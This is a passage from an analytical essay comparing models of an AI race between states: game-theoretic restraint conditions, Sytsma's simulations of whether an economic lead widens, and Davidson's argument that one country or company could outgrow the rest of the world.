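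The physicist Arthur Compton said it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending humanity with the first atomic test. The Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" expressed the opposite view, and a government that held that view would race in this model.

In the model, a smaller prize also makes restraint easier. If W is 0.7 instead of 1, mutual restraint becomes stable once C reaches about 0.8. Katzke and Futerman seem to argue the opposite, that governments should hold back because the advantage would be decisive. Both arguments can be right if the dangers grow faster than the prize.

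A more important difference is what restraint achieves. When both states pause in Roussel and colleagues' model, one of them still wins eventually, but more safely. In *The Manhattan Trap*, restraint means that nobody builds superintelligence and the balance of power stays as it is. Katzke and Futerman assume that governments think defeat and extinction are equally bad. In Roussel and colleagues' model, such a government has a C of 0 and would race. Katzke and Futerman's case therefore needs an agreement that prevents superintelligence for a long time, not just an agreement to compete more carefully.

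If one state is well ahead, it may pause while its rival races. Suppose the leader would have an 88% chance of winning if both states made the same choice, and C is 2. The leader then pauses even if its rival races, and the rival races because this raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%. The leader's caution can therefore make racing worthwhile for a follower that would otherwise have little chance of winning.

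Researchers at RAND have also modelled both possibilities. Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, account for what states gain on the way to AGI, how severe they think the dangers are and when they expect AGI to arrive. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, suggests that adding risks that build up, such as misuse and misalignment, to the model could create conditions for cooperation.

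### If the rival races anyway

In the trust dilemma, the best response to a rival that races is to race too. Katzke and Futerman therefore can't persuade a government not to race if it is certain that China will build superintelligence whatever America does. They can only warn it that the race will be dangerous.

Rendall and colleagues doubt that such a race has begun. They don't see the secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race, and they note that even the United States has repeatedly loosened its limits on chip sales to China. But they think China may feel compelled to race if talk of an AI race takes hold. Mateusz, a researcher at Convergence Analysis, where Katzke also worked on *The Manhattan Trap*, similarly argues that the proposed American crash program could start the race it is meant to win.

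Mateusz also considers what happens if America and China both race and superintelligence turns out not to be decisive. With a partial advantage, America might negotiate from a stronger position but still be unable to impose its values. The two countries could then end up in another Cold War, with more destructive weapons than before.

### If alignment is easy

Easy alignment would remove the danger of losing control, but it could make the other two dangers worse. An AI that obeyed its owners perfectly would be more useful in a coup, and rivals would have more reason to fear it.

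A lower chance of catastrophe would also make racing more tempting. With a 15% chance of catastrophe from racing, Roussel and colleagues' formula makes mutual restraint stable only when C is at least 1.6. If the chance were 2%, C would have to be at least 3.5. Katzke and Futerman's conclusion would then depend mostly on war and the concentration of power, and Rendall and colleagues doubt the risk of war.

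### If nobody can verify an agreement

Arms control treaties are rare partly because inspectors who see enough to catch cheating may also see military secrets. The problem is smaller if a weapon is easy to tell apart from civilian technology and the economy doesn't depend on it. Katzke and Futerman concede that AI in general meets neither condition. They think a superintelligence project would be different because it would need the largest data centres, which satellites can see, and because nobody would be using superintelligence yet.

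The claim that countries could enforce an agreement not to build superintelligence is least convincing in a slow takeoff, because companies would approach superintelligence by improving systems they already sell, using data centres that also serve ordinary customers. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that control would be harder if developers could spread training over many sites or if better algorithms greatly reduced the computing power they needed. Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware. In a fast takeoff, a project might be easier to identify, but a country that cheated could finish before anyone responded.

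Inspections are also in tension with Armstrong's finding that teams take more risks when they know each other's capabilities. Inspectors would ideally reveal whether a country was building a superintelligence without revealing how good its researchers were. Armstrong and colleagues recognise that secrecy also makes it harder for teams to trust each other and reach agreements.

Katzke and Futerman reply that critics set too high a standard for verification. If a race is as dangerous as Katzke and Futerman say, a country gains nothing by cheating unless it expects the other to cheat, so imperfect inspections could be enough. They consider political will a bigger obstacle than technology. But this holds only if both governments agree about the danger. A government that was confident it could control a superintelligence and avoid a war would value racing alone at far more than 2, and inspecting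 its data centres would not reveal that confidence.

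## When a lead widens and when it closes: an economic model

Katzke and Futerman expect gradual advances in AI to spread across borders, whereas Aschenbrenner and Amodei expect a country that gets ahead to pull further ahead. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma 2026) uses an economic model to find the conditions under which each side would be right.

Sytsma defines a decisive economic advantage as a state of the economy in which an early lead reinforces itself. The leader's productivity and income pull away from the follower's, and the follower can't realistically restore the balance in time to matter unless there is a large outside shock. The size of a lead doesn't show whether it is decisive, because a large lead can be shrinking and a small one growing. A decisive economic advantage also differs from Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage, because a much richer country can't necessarily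 force others to obey it.

Sytsma's shorter article, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, uses the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example. In January 2025, DeepSeek released a model that appeared to match the best American ones at a fraction of the cost, despite American limits on chip exports. The release narrowed the gap between what the best Chinese and American models could do, but it didn't give China more data centres or necessarily lead Chinese businesses to use more AI.

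### Technology, deployment and hardware

The model has two economies, a leader and a follower, each of which can be a country or a group of countries. It tracks the gaps between them in technology quality, deployment and hardware. Technology quality is how much each unit of human or AI labour produces. Deployment is how much AI labour an economy uses. Hardware is the chips, data centres and electricity available to run that AI.

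Sytsma assumes that AI can do any job a person can, so deploying more AI is like hiring more workers. Suppose the follower has one AI worker per person and the leader has nine, each as productive as a person. Counting both people and AI, the follower then has two workers per person and the leader has ten, or five times as many.

The model measures each gap as the natural logarithm of the ratio between leader and follower. A gap of 0 means they are equal, 0.69 means the leader has twice as much, and 4.6 means it has 100 times as much. Each time the gap doubles, the ratio is squared, going from 2 to 4, 16 and then 256. A gap that grows by a steady percentage each year therefore produces a ratio that grows faster and faster.

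| Gap | Change per year |
|---|---|
| Technology (Δx) | φ + λxΔx + β × (Δz or Δh, whichever is smaller) |
| Deployment (Δz) | ξ + ρΔx + λzΔz − τ × (any amount by which Δz exceeds Δh) |
| Hardware (Δh) | ψ + μΔy + λhΔh |

The terms φ, ξ and ψ represent temporary advantages that the leader has for reasons outside the model, such as better research institutions or lighter regulation.

Each λ measures how a gap affects its own growth. When λ is negative, the gap tends to close as the follower copies and invests. At λ = −0.14, the gap halves in about five years. When λx is positive, better AI helps its owner build still better AI, which is an intelligence explosion.

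The remaining coefficients link the gaps to each other. Better technology leads to more deployment (ρ), and the leader learns how to improve its AI by running more of it (β). It learns only from the AI that its hardware can support, even if it wants to deploy more. Scarce hardware also holds back deployment itself (τ). A richer leader can spend more on hardware (μ).

The income gap, Δy, combines the technology and deployment gaps with a gap in ordinary capital such as buildings and machines. If investors respond immediately to higher productivity, Δy equals Δx + Δz. If a country has to build up its capital slowly from savings, Δy is at first 70% of that sum. A combined gap of 1 would make the leader 2.7 times as rich with fast investment, but about twice as rich at first with slow investment.

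### What makes a gap grow

The outside advantages eventually fade, so the long-run outcome depends on the other coefficients. If λx is positive, the technology gap keeps growing even if the leader learns nothing from deployment.

A gap can also grow when λx is negative and technology does spread to the follower. Better AI leads to more deployment, which leads to better AI, and Sytsma calls this loop a development flywheel. If there is plenty of hardware, the gap grows when

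βρ > λxλz

The left side is the strength of the loop. The right side is the combined strength of the forces that close the technology and deployment gaps.

If hardware is scarce, the leader can't run more AI just because its AI has improved. It has to use its higher income to buy hardware first, then learn from the AI it runs on that hardware. The gap grows when

βμ > λx(λh + μ)

Sytsma calls this a hardware moat, because a shortage that seems to limit the leader can also keep the follower out.

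In Sytsma's "stable gap" example, whether the gap grows or closes depends on hardware. All three λs are −0.15, β is 0.2, ρ is 0.4 and μ is 0.05. With plentiful hardware, βρ = 0.08 is greater than λxλz = 0.0225, so the gap grows. With scarce hardware, βμ = 0.01 is less than λx(λh + μ) = 0.015, so the gap closes.

To see why, suppose the technology gap is 1. With plentiful hardware, better technology adds 0.4 a year to the deployment gap, which levels off at about 2.7. Learning from that extra deployment adds about 0.53 a year to the technology gap, while the follower's catching up removes only 0.15, so the gap widens. With scarce hardware, the leader's extra income supports a hardware gap of only 0.5. Learning then adds just 0.1 a year to the technology gap, less than the 0.15 removed, so the gap narrows.

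When hardware is scarce, the gap in this example closes slowly, eventually taking about 32 years to halve. Over the 20 years that Sytsma studies, it looks almost constant. The example is also close to the dividing line between a closing gap and a widening one. If β and μ were each a fifth higher, the gap would grow, but it would take nearly 190 years to double.

Here are the same two comparisons for all four of Sytsma's examples:

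| Example | λx | Plentiful hardware | Scarce hardware | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling wall | −0.25 | 0.005 < 0.0625 | 0.0005 < 0.06 | Closes either way |
| Stable gap | −0.15 | 0.08 > 0.0225 | 0.01 < 0.015 | Grows only with plentiful hardware |
| Development flywheel | −0.20 | 0.81 > 0.04 | 0.09 > 0.02 | Grows either way |
| Intelligence explosion | 0.10 | 0.01 > −0.01 | 0.015 > 0.005 | Grows either way |

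In the development flywheel example, every gap would halve on its own in about three and a half years, and AI is no more productive than people. The gap still grows because the leader learns a lot from deployment and puts much of its extra income into hardware.

### Why a longer head start changes the size of the gap more than its direction

The size of the lead doesn't appear in either condition. A longer head start makes the initial gap larger, but the coefficients determine whether it then grows or shrinks. Suppose an income gap either grows or shrinks at a rate of 0.15 a year.

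| Leader's income at the start | After 20 years of growth in the gap | After 20 years of shrinkage |
|---|---|---|
| 11% higher | 7 times the follower's | 0.5% higher |
| 49% higher | About 3,000 times the follower's | 2% higher |

A larger initial lead matters a great deal if the gap grows and very little if it shrinks. On this view, a government that spends heavily to lengthen its lead may gain little unless leads in AI tend to grow.

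In Sytsma's simulations, "head start" means how long the outside advantages widen the gaps at full strength before fading, not how many months the follower trails. An outside advantage of 0.5 a year makes the leader's technology about 65% better after one year. An advantage of 1 a year, the highest Sytsma allows, makes it about seven times as good after two years.

### What happened in 4,000 simulations

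Nobody knows the true values of the coefficients, so Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times, each time drawing every coefficient uniformly at random from its range.

| Coefficient | Range | Basis for the range |
|---|---|---|
| λx, technology's effect on itself | −0.30 to 0.50 | How quickly research loses its value, and estimates of how much automated AI research would speed up progress |
| λz, deployment's effect on itself | −0.36 to −0.09 | The spread of smartphones |
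| λh, hardware's effect on itself | −0.37 to −0.10 | Construction times for chip factories and data centres |
| μ, income spent on hardware | 0.003 to 0.1 | Spending of 0.3% to 10% of national income |
| β and ρ, the links between technology and deployment | 0 to 1 | No historical evidence |
| τ, the limit set by scarce hardware | 0.1 to 0.9 | No historical evidence |

The bottom of the range for μ is close to current worldwide spending on cloud computing, while the top would be a mobilisation on the scale of a war.

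Sytsma looked for runs in which the leader became 100 times as rich as the follower within 20 years. If the two started equal, the leader's economy would have to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower's. If a leader that rich spent a tenth of its income on hardware, that would be ten times the follower's entire income.

| Head start | Gap closes, fast investment | Gap closes, slow investment | 100-fold gap, fast investment | 100-fold gap, slow investment |
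|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20% | 24% | 46% | 39% |
| 6 months | 20% | 22% | 53% | 45% |
| 12 months | 21% | 20% | 57% | 46% |
| 24 months | 22% | 20% | 62% | 58% |

A longer head start barely changed the share of runs in which the gap closed, but it considerably raised the share in which the gap reached 100-fold. Slow investment delayed very large gaps but seldom prevented the leader from pulling away.

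Of the 2,024 runs that reached a 100-fold gap, 1,942 (96%) had a positive λx. Of the rest, 80 reached it through the hardware moat and only two through the development flywheel alone. The median time to a 100-fold gap was about 10 years with an intelligence explosion and about 14.5 years without one. A few runs with an intelligence explosion took only three years.

Only two runs relied on the flywheel alone because deployment usually outgrew the hardware, even when the leader was learning a lot from deployment. Judging by Sytsma's ranges, about 86% of the runs without an intelligence explosion would have met the flywheel condition if hardware had always been plentiful. In the simulations, the gap grew in only about 44% of those runs. Scarce hardware can protect the leader by shutting the follower out, but in this model it more often protects the follower.

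### Why the percentages are not forecasts

About half of all runs reached a 100-fold gap, but that share depends on the range Sytsma chose for λx, so it doesn't mean there is a 50% chance of one country becoming 100 times as rich as another. Sytsma drew λx evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so about 62% of the runs had a positive value and therefore an intelligence explosion. Roughly 78% of those runs reached a 100-fold gap, compared with about 5% of the others.

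Someone who puts the chance of an intelligence explosion at 20%, but accepts the rest of the model, should put the chance of a 100-fold gap at about 20%. If they put the chance of an explosion at 5%, the chance of that gap would be about 9%. We can't learn from the simulations which estimate of an explosion is right, because that depends on whether AI advances have begun to speed up further AI research.

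The top of the range for λx comes from a rough calculation based on work by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson. Better software already doubles the effective computing power available to AI about every six months. Sytsma assumes that automated research would make this four times as fast, that half of the progress would matter to the wider economy, and that the leader would keep a quarter of the gain. The technology gap would then grow by about 0.53 a year.

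But this is a fixed amount per year, while the model assumes growth in proportion to the gap. The two match only when the gap is 1, meaning the leader's technology is 2.7 times as good as the follower's. For larger gaps, the model's explosion is faster than the calculation supports, and for smaller ones it is slower. The calculation also assumes that only the leader has automated its AI research. If the follower does the same a few months later, as it might in a slow takeoff, most of the difference in speed disappears.

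Sytsma also keeps the coefficients constant for 20 years, so shortages of ideas, chips or electricity never slow an intelligence explosion. If a technology gap of 0.25 instead grew with a λx of 0.5 for two years and then shrank with a λx of −0.14, the leader's technology would be about twice as good as the follower's at the peak, but only 40% better five years later, ignoring the effects of deployment. A short intelligence explosion can therefore produce a temporary lead.

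The explosion in this model is much slower than Bostrom's takeoff of minutes to days. With the highest λx that Sytsma allows, a technology gap takes about 17 months to double without help from deployment. The simulations are therefore more useful for thinking about competition over several years than about a sudden jump.

Sytsma counts a gap as growing even if it grows very slowly. In 1,132 runs, the gap grew but didn't reach 100-fold within 20 years, and the leader ended up only 1.3 times as rich as the follower on average. That takes growth about 1.3 percentage points a year faster than the follower's. Few people would call that lead decisive. Gaps close in only about a fifth of runs, but this is much less alarming than it sounds because many of the other gaps hardly grow.

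### How fast technology spreads, and how much better technology matters

Even at the fastest rate of diffusion in Sytsma's simulations, a technology gap takes 2.3 years to halve. Rivals may copy AI advances much more quickly than that. Foreign Affairs' *How AI Innovation Becomes Geopolitical Power* (2026) predicts that discoveries made with AI will spread rapidly to America's rivals, and that the United States will have only a short time to turn them into a lasting strategic advantage.

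*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a follower that closes about 10.6% of the capability gap each month by learning from the leader, on top of its own research. At that rate, diffusion alone would halve the gap in six and a half months, more than four times as fast as anything in Sytsma's simulations. Gan chose the rate to fit a scenario in which the follower starts six months behind and needs a year to catch a leader that has stopped, so it isn't a measurement of how quickly AI spreads.

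Sytsma's conclusions depend heavily on this difference. If technology in the development flywheel example spread at Gan's rate, λx would be about −1.28. The gap would still grow if hardware were plentiful, but it would close if hardware were scarce.

Better technology also may not lead to much more deployment. In Harvard Gazette's *Who’ll win AI race?* (2026), the economist Jason Furman compares the best AI models to cars that can go 300, 400 or 500 miles an hour. The extra speed matters to racing drivers, but most people would do just as well with a car that goes 100. If most businesses are satisfied with a model well short of the best, ρ is small and the flywheel is weak. Furman makes an exception for cybersecurity and military espionage, where the second-best model may not be good enough.

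He also points out that customers can easily switch from Claude to ChatGPT. A social network is harder to leave because people want to be where their friends are. Easy switching makes it less likely that one AI company will dominate the market, but it is weaker evidence about countries, since both products are American.

### Whether the follower can stop the leader

Sytsma then tested two policies that the follower could adopt once the leader was five times as rich. Full-stack denial restricts the leader's access to advanced chips and the supplies it needs to build data centres. Ecosystem containment is meant to keep the leader's AI out of other countries' markets, for example through technical standards and government purchasing rules. In the model, each policy changes several coefficients from then on. For example, the strong version of denial cuts β and μ by 30% and lowers λx by 0.06.

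The table gives the share of 100-fold gaps that each policy prevented.

| Policy | With an intelligence explosion | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Weak denial | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| Medium denial | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| Strong denial | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Strong containment | 0.8% | 19.3% |

Denial works much better without an explosion because it can break the loop between income, hardware and learning. During an explosion, the technology gap reinforces itself, so limiting hardware and deployment mostly slows the gap's effect on income. The size of the policy also matters, since lowering λx by 0.06 from 0.4 makes little difference. A policy that reached further into the leader's research might do better.

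The 92.8% comes from only about 80 runs, and "prevented" means that the gap was below 100-fold at the end of year 20. In runs without an explosion where the gap still reached 100-fold, strong denial delayed that point by nearly seven years on average. These gaps typically took about 14 years to reach 100-fold, so a seven-year delay is often enough to push them past the end of the simulation. Strong denial may therefore have only postponed some of the gaps counted as prevented, although 85.5% of the roughly 80 runs also stayed below 50-fold.

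These results are in some tension with the definition of a decisive economic advantage, which says that nothing the follower can do will restore the balance. If the follower can restore it through denial, the advantage in many of the runs without an explosion wasn't decisive to begin with. Sytsma checks whether a gap grows under fixed conditions, which is easier to calculate than whether a government could change those conditions.

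In Sytsma's test the follower restricts the leader, so the results also don't test American chip controls on China, which are a leader's attempt to hold back a follower. A country with a fifth of its rival's income would usually struggle to restrict that rival unless it controlled something the leader couldn't replace, such as an essential part of the chip supply. But in the model, the follower's policy is equally strong however poor the follower has become.

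Sytsma concludes that acting early matters more than acting forcefully. With an intelligence explosion, strong denial prevented about a quarter of the 100-fold gaps if it began early, compared with 11.5% if it began when the leader was five times as rich. But the forces in the model are all proportional to the gaps, so a policy strong enough to shrink a twofold gap can also shrink a 50-fold gap, as long as technology, deployment and hardware are in the same proportion to each other. Acting late leaves a larger gap to close and less time before year 20. The more serious problem with waiting, which the model leaves out, may be that a follower that has fallen far behind can no longer carry out the policy.

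### Gaps that stop growing

Because the model is linear, once the outside advantages have faded, a gap can only shrink towards zero or grow without limit. Sytsma notes that if catching up became easier as the gap widened, a growing gap would instead level off at some large but finite size.

Suppose the gap, measured in natural logs, grows by 10% a year, but catch-up by the follower shrinks it each year by 0.02 times its square. The gap stops growing when it reaches 5, with the leader about 150 times as rich as the follower. If the catch-up effect is 0.05 times the square, the gap stops at 2, with the leader about seven times as rich. A limit on the gap may therefore make a great deal of practical difference to the follower or very little.

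Bostrom doubted that the benefits of copying keep increasing with the gap, and economic history gives him some support. Benhabib and Spiegel (2005), in *Human Capital and Technology Diffusion*, compared a model in which followers always catch up with one in which a country with too little human capital can fall further behind. Data on countries from 1960 to 1995 supported the second model. This is probably less relevant to China and the United States today, since both have the capital and researchers to use each other's ideas, but it could apply to either country if it fell far behind.

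A lead can also last without growing. In Gan's model, the leader keeps its advantage in its own research, whereas Sytsma's outside advantages fade. Suppose the leader gains 10 points of capability a month, the follower gains 2 from its own research, and diffusion closes 10% of the gap each month. The gap levels off at 80 points, where diffusion gives the follower the other 8 points a month it needs to keep pace. The follower then stays eight months behind for as long as these conditions last. Sytsma's division into closing and growing gaps leaves out this steady gap.

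### Accidents, allies and companies

Sytsma assumes that AI is always reliable and under human control, so a leader in the model can deploy as much AI as its hardware allows without alignment failures or misuse. The results therefore show what a country could gain by staying ahead but leave out the dangers that Katzke and Futerman think would make racing self-defeating. A serious accident could also end the lead, especially if the leader had to switch off the systems its economy depended on.

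The model has only two sides, so no other country can join the follower, sell to both sides or withhold something the leader needs. This is a major omission because chip production depends on companies in several countries. A follower with rich allies could draw on their markets, capital and research, so the gap between it and the leader would matter less, though allies could equally help the leader.

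The model also assumes that AI can replace people in any job, which may overstate the effect of deployment. Sytsma relaxes this assumption in an appendix. If people remained essential and AI contributed about as much labour as they did, 10% more AI would add only about 5% to effective labour. A deployment gap would then raise income more slowly. Sytsma thinks a decisive economic advantage would still be possible, but it might develop at a different speed.

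The results apply more naturally to countries than to companies, because the hardware moat depends on the share of its total income that an economy reinvests. A company could run a similar reinvestment loop, but only with its own revenue.

Sytsma also leaves open whether a richer country could turn its income into military or political power. Tom Davidson has argued that economic growth alone could let one country outproduce the rest of the world, which would make that question more important.

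## How one country could outgrow the rest and make its lead permanent

In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, which the research group Forethought published in August 2025, Tom Davidson considers a simpler possibility than Sytsma's, which is that after AGI a larger economy might grow faster just because it is larger. The leading country could then eventually produce more than 99% of the world's output. Davidson thinks this could give it a decisive strategic advantage without any aggression toward other countries. He calls the essay speculative and leaves aside whether rivals would use force to stop the leader.

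### Why a larger economy might grow faster

In recent history, countries have doubled their output roughly every 30 years. If two countries grow at the same steady rate, their relative sizes never change. On Davidson's figures, the American economy is eight times as large as Britain's, and it would still be eight times as large a century from now.

He thinks this could change once AI and robots can do both intellectual and physical work. A rich country today can buy more machines, but it can't manufacture workers. After AGI, it could spend its income on chips and robots that do the work of people, then spend what they earn on more of them. Some would also invent better technology, so each round would be quicker than the last. Economists call growth superexponential when its rate keeps rising.

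Davidson illustrates it with the equation

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Here Y₀ is a country's output at the start, t is time in years, and k sets how strongly growth depends on size. The economy's growth rate is k times its current output, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast.

Suppose k is 0.02 a year, the leader starts with an output of 1 and the follower starts with 0.7.

| Year | Leader's output | Follower's output | Ratio | Leader's growth rate | Follower's growth rate |
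|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.7 | 1.4 | 2% | 1.4% |
| 20 | 1.7 | 1.0 | 1.7 | 3% | 1.9% |
| 40 | 5 | 1.6 | 3.1 | 10% | 3.2% |
| 45 | 10 | 1.9 | 5.3 | 20% | 3.8% |
| 49 | 50 | 2.2 | 22 | 100% | 4.5% |

The follower stays about 21 years behind, but the distance between the two countries grows, as it does between Kokotajlo's two cars.

In year 50 the leader's output would become infinite, which is impossible, so the equation can only describe a limited period of acceleration. Davidson's argument requires much less acceleration. If one economy is 50% larger than another and both grow by 3% a year, the larger one is about 14 years ahead. If growth later sped up until output doubled every two years, a 14-year lead would equal seven doublings. The leader would then be 128 times as large and produce over 99% of the two countries' combined output. Davidson thinks factories and AI could eventually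 double in weeks.

The equation also gives both countries the same k. If the follower put more of its income into robots and chips, so that its k was 0.03, it would overtake the leader after about 43 years. This may matter for China, which Davidson thinks could do especially well if superintelligence requires an enormous amount of construction.

### Half of the world's output

The reasoning above applies to countries that grow using only their own resources. Countries that trade benefit from each other's growth, so Davidson thinks the outcome depends on the size of the whole trading bloc. The United States produces about 25% of world output. If it stopped trading with other countries, those producing the other 75% could keep trading with each other and outgrow it. A country therefore needs more than half of world output, by itself or with allies. It could then refuse to trade with everyone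 else and still outgrow them, so it could insist on trade terms that kept it ahead.

Davidson doubts that the United States could raise its share of world output from 25% to more than half by bargaining, because its share would shrink toward zero if it rejected the deal. But a lead in AI might raise its share that far. Britain's share of world output rose from about 1% in 1500 to 8% in 1900. If American output rose eightfold relative to everyone else's, the United States would produce about 73% of world output. The same increase would take China from about 20% to two-thirds.

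This comparison is loose because Britain's rise took four centuries and began long before the Industrial Revolution, and because a country that starts at 1% has far more room to grow than one that starts at 25%. But the United States would need an increase of just over threefold, not eightfold.

Davidson also says that the United States and its allies already produce a majority of world output. His figures for America, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia add up to about 50.5%, so the group would lose its majority if Australia left. Adjusting for price differences between countries lowers America's share to about 15% and the group's to well below half. The adjusted figures may be a better guide to which countries have the workers and factories that a robot economy would start from.

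### Depending on foreign suppliers

No country can make everything it needs. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines, and without it the United States would have to work out for itself how to build them before it could make the best chips. Davidson accepts that a sudden end to trade might cut output everywhere to a third of its previous level. But if everyone lost the same proportion, a country with more than half of world output would still have more than half. It could also withdraw from trade gradually, or threaten to leave to get a deal that spared everyone the loss. If output were doubling every year, or even every week, it would soon recover.

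Davidson finds this objection unconvincing, but his answer depends on both sides losing about the same share of their output. Suppose a country produced 60% of world output, and its output then fell to a third while the rest of the world's fell only to half. Both sides would then produce the same amount, and the leader would have lost its majority. That could easily happen if ASML and Taiwan's chip factories were on the other side.

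### Whether the leader can keep its technology to itself

Davidson takes diffusion much more seriously. Followers can copy what the leader had to discover, which helped Japan and later China grow much faster than the United States for decades. The White House's *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) calls the last 25 years "a great convergence" because many developing countries grew faster than the richest ones.

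Advances in AI can spread with very little help from the developers who made them. When OpenAI announced o1, an early reasoning model, it showed a graph of how the model's performance improved as it used more computing power on each answer. Davidson thinks the announcement alone made similar systems much easier to build. Developers can also pay to use a competitor's AI and train their own on its output, and engineers can take apart a chip or a robot to learn how it works.

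A government that wanted its country to outgrow the rest of the world would have to block many profitable sales abroad. Suppose a sale adds $10 billion to American output, and foreign firms learn enough from it to add $50 billion to foreign output. America becomes richer, but its share of world output falls. The American seller and the foreign buyer both gain, so neither has a reason to refuse. In principle the government could charge foreigners for everything they learn, but Davidson thinks this would take very impressive coordination.

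He expects a lot of diffusion by default because American AI would be most valuable when combined with the world's factories, workers and raw materials, most of which are outside the United States. For example, it might show workers in Germany how to use their existing machines to build a new kind of robot, which would then build more robots. An American AI company with no competitors might charge enough to keep most of the profit, while competition might leave most of it to the German manufacturers. Either way, the robots would be in Germany. If the American government banned such sales, its AI companies would lose a lot of revenue and might lose their customers to Chinese companies.

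American policy encourages these sales. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) compares AI to the Industrial Revolution, when industrialising countries outgrew the rest, and says the government is "establishing global dominance through technology exports". If Davidson is right, those exports could make America richer but make it harder for it to outgrow other countries.

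Technology can also spread very slowly. According to Coefficient Giving's *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026), Mali's income per person was about a fifth of Britain's in 1800 and is about a twenty-fifth today, although the benefits of industrial technology eventually reached the whole world. Germany and China have far more factories and engineers than Mali, so they would probably catch up much faster. A leader could therefore outgrow most countries without outgrowing its main rival.

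Davidson tentatively concludes that the leading country could outgrow the rest of the world, but only if it made a large and well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. He thinks the most likely way is for America and its allies to extend their chip controls to outgrow authoritarian countries. A small group might also stage a coup, run the government with obedient AIs and block any trade that helped foreigners catch up. Without a coup, many Americans would probably object to making everyone poorer, themselves included, just to leave other democracies behind.

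He says he is least sure about this part of the essay. He leaves open whether American companies could tell their AIs not to help foreign customers copy new products. Restricting their AIs this way would be easier if the United States gained near-unilateral control of the most advanced AI, a danger he discusses in the European Center for Populism Studies interview *Superintelligent AI Could Be Used to Undermine Democracy or Entrench Authoritarian Power*.

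### The danger of a precedent

If a bloc outgrew everyone else, its members would learn how to do the same to each other. Davidson imagines 100 people who each control an equal share of the economy. Fifty-one of them form a bloc and outgrow the other 49. Then 26 of the 51 outgrow the other 25, and so on. People who foresaw this might prefer that no bloc form in the first place.

Davidson thinks a single country is less likely to split, because its government could stop half of the economy from breaking away. An alliance might also hold together if its members shared an ideology such as democracy and no smaller group had an equally strong cause. Its members could perhaps use AI to make promises they couldn't break, or they might accept the risk of a split. But an alliance with only 50.5% of world output would be fragile, since almost any member could threaten to end its majority by leaving.

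### How a temporary lead could become permanent

Even a country that had outgrown the rest of the world might not stay ahead forever. Once it reached the limits of what technology can do, it would stop growing, and other countries would catch up, however far behind they were.

The leader could keep its advantage even after rivals caught up technologically if it claimed resources that nobody owns while it was still ahead. The most important is sunlight, because less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. Suppose the leader produced 90% of world output and took 90% of the solar system's energy. Its rivals could later match its technology and still have only a tenth of the energy. *How to make the future better* applies the same argument to companies as well as countries.

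Davidson leaves open whether a country with 60% of world output could take more than 60% of the resources in space. If it couldn't, expanding into space would preserve its lead without making it dominant. Other countries would have good reason to resist a country that tried to take everything, because success would make it strong enough to rule them. But the leader might convince them that it would respect their independence, or being first might let it take more than its share of the world economy would suggest.

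Rockets could be one such advantage. Podcast notes from Forethought suggest that SpaceX could give the United States around 99% of the world's launch capacity once its Starship rocket is flying. The country produces a quarter of world output, but it could then control nearly all access to space, at least until others built comparable rockets.

Industry in space might also grow very quickly from a small start. *3 stages of competition for the long term future*, a post on the EA Forum, considers a Dyson swarm, a vast number of solar panels orbiting the sun. The panels would power asteroid mining, which would supply material for more panels. The post estimates that a competitor who started four years late would need to invest about 80 times as much to catch up, or $40 billion to match an initial $500 million. The leader could also place its panels closer to the sun and shade everyone else's.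 Competitors would then keep moving closer until their panels could no longer withstand the heat.

The post gives a subjective estimate of 20 to 60 years for building a full swarm. In the comments, one reader doubts that anyone would get a long head start, because machines that could copy themselves in space could presumably do so on Earth too, so everyone who had them would already be racing to grow. Davidson also comments that Earth has so much room for growth that one country might become dominant before space made any difference.

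### Whether a company could do it

Davidson thinks a company is less likely than a country to outgrow the world, but he finds it "surprisingly plausible" that one could. The company would first need a monopoly on the best AI. It might automate its research before anyone else, then use its better algorithms to attract investment and buy up most of the world's AI chips. It might also lobby for helpful regulations or sabotage its competitors. Since AI would eventually do nearly all of the world's intellectual work, a company with this monopoly would control nearly all of that work.

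A country that led in AI would still need factories and machines to outgrow the rest. Davidson estimates that the world's physical capital is worth about $400 trillion, so even a company that spent $1 trillion a year couldn't buy enough. It would need machines that build more machines. If it started with $1 trillion worth and they doubled every month, it would have $512 trillion worth after nine months, more than the rest of the world. But Davidson estimates that soon after AGI, physical capital would take about a year to double. At that rate, $1 trillion would grow to only about $1.7 trillion in nine months.

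The company would have to finish before its competitors had equally good AI. Otherwise the rest of the world, which has more factories, would make more machines in the next round. It would also learn more from making them, so its technology would pull ahead too.

Davidson originally counted from when the company reached AGI. He later edited the essay to count from just after a software intelligence explosion, when the company would have much better AI and its machines might double much faster. In the comments, he describes the case he finds most plausible, though he would still bet against it. It involves a six-month lead, about $250 billion of physical capital, and machines that double in about a month at first and then faster. To pass $400 trillion in six months, they would have to double every 17 days on average.

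The target may be lower than $400 trillion, because much of the world's capital is housing, which doesn't help anyone build robots. A company also has one advantage over a country, because its managers can refuse any sale that would help others catch up. But its own government would have strong security reasons to intervene before it became that powerful.

### Whether six months is enough

In the comments, Davidson also answered Kokotajlo's claim that a six-month lead could be enough for China, or perhaps even Israel. He agreed that such a lead would be a big advantage if takeoff were as fast as in *AI 2027*. He estimated that the leader might have the equivalent of 1,000 times as many researchers, each much smarter and thinking four times as fast, and that its rivals might therefore be too slow to copy its products.

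But Davidson expects the software explosion to run out, after which other countries would soon have AI about as good as the leader's. If the leader still needed many years to build its robots and factories, those countries would have time to catch up. Kokotajlo expects the improvements in software and the growth of industry to overlap. He thinks that by the time a rival had closed the six-month gap in AI, the leader would already have more than half of the output that matters for future growth.

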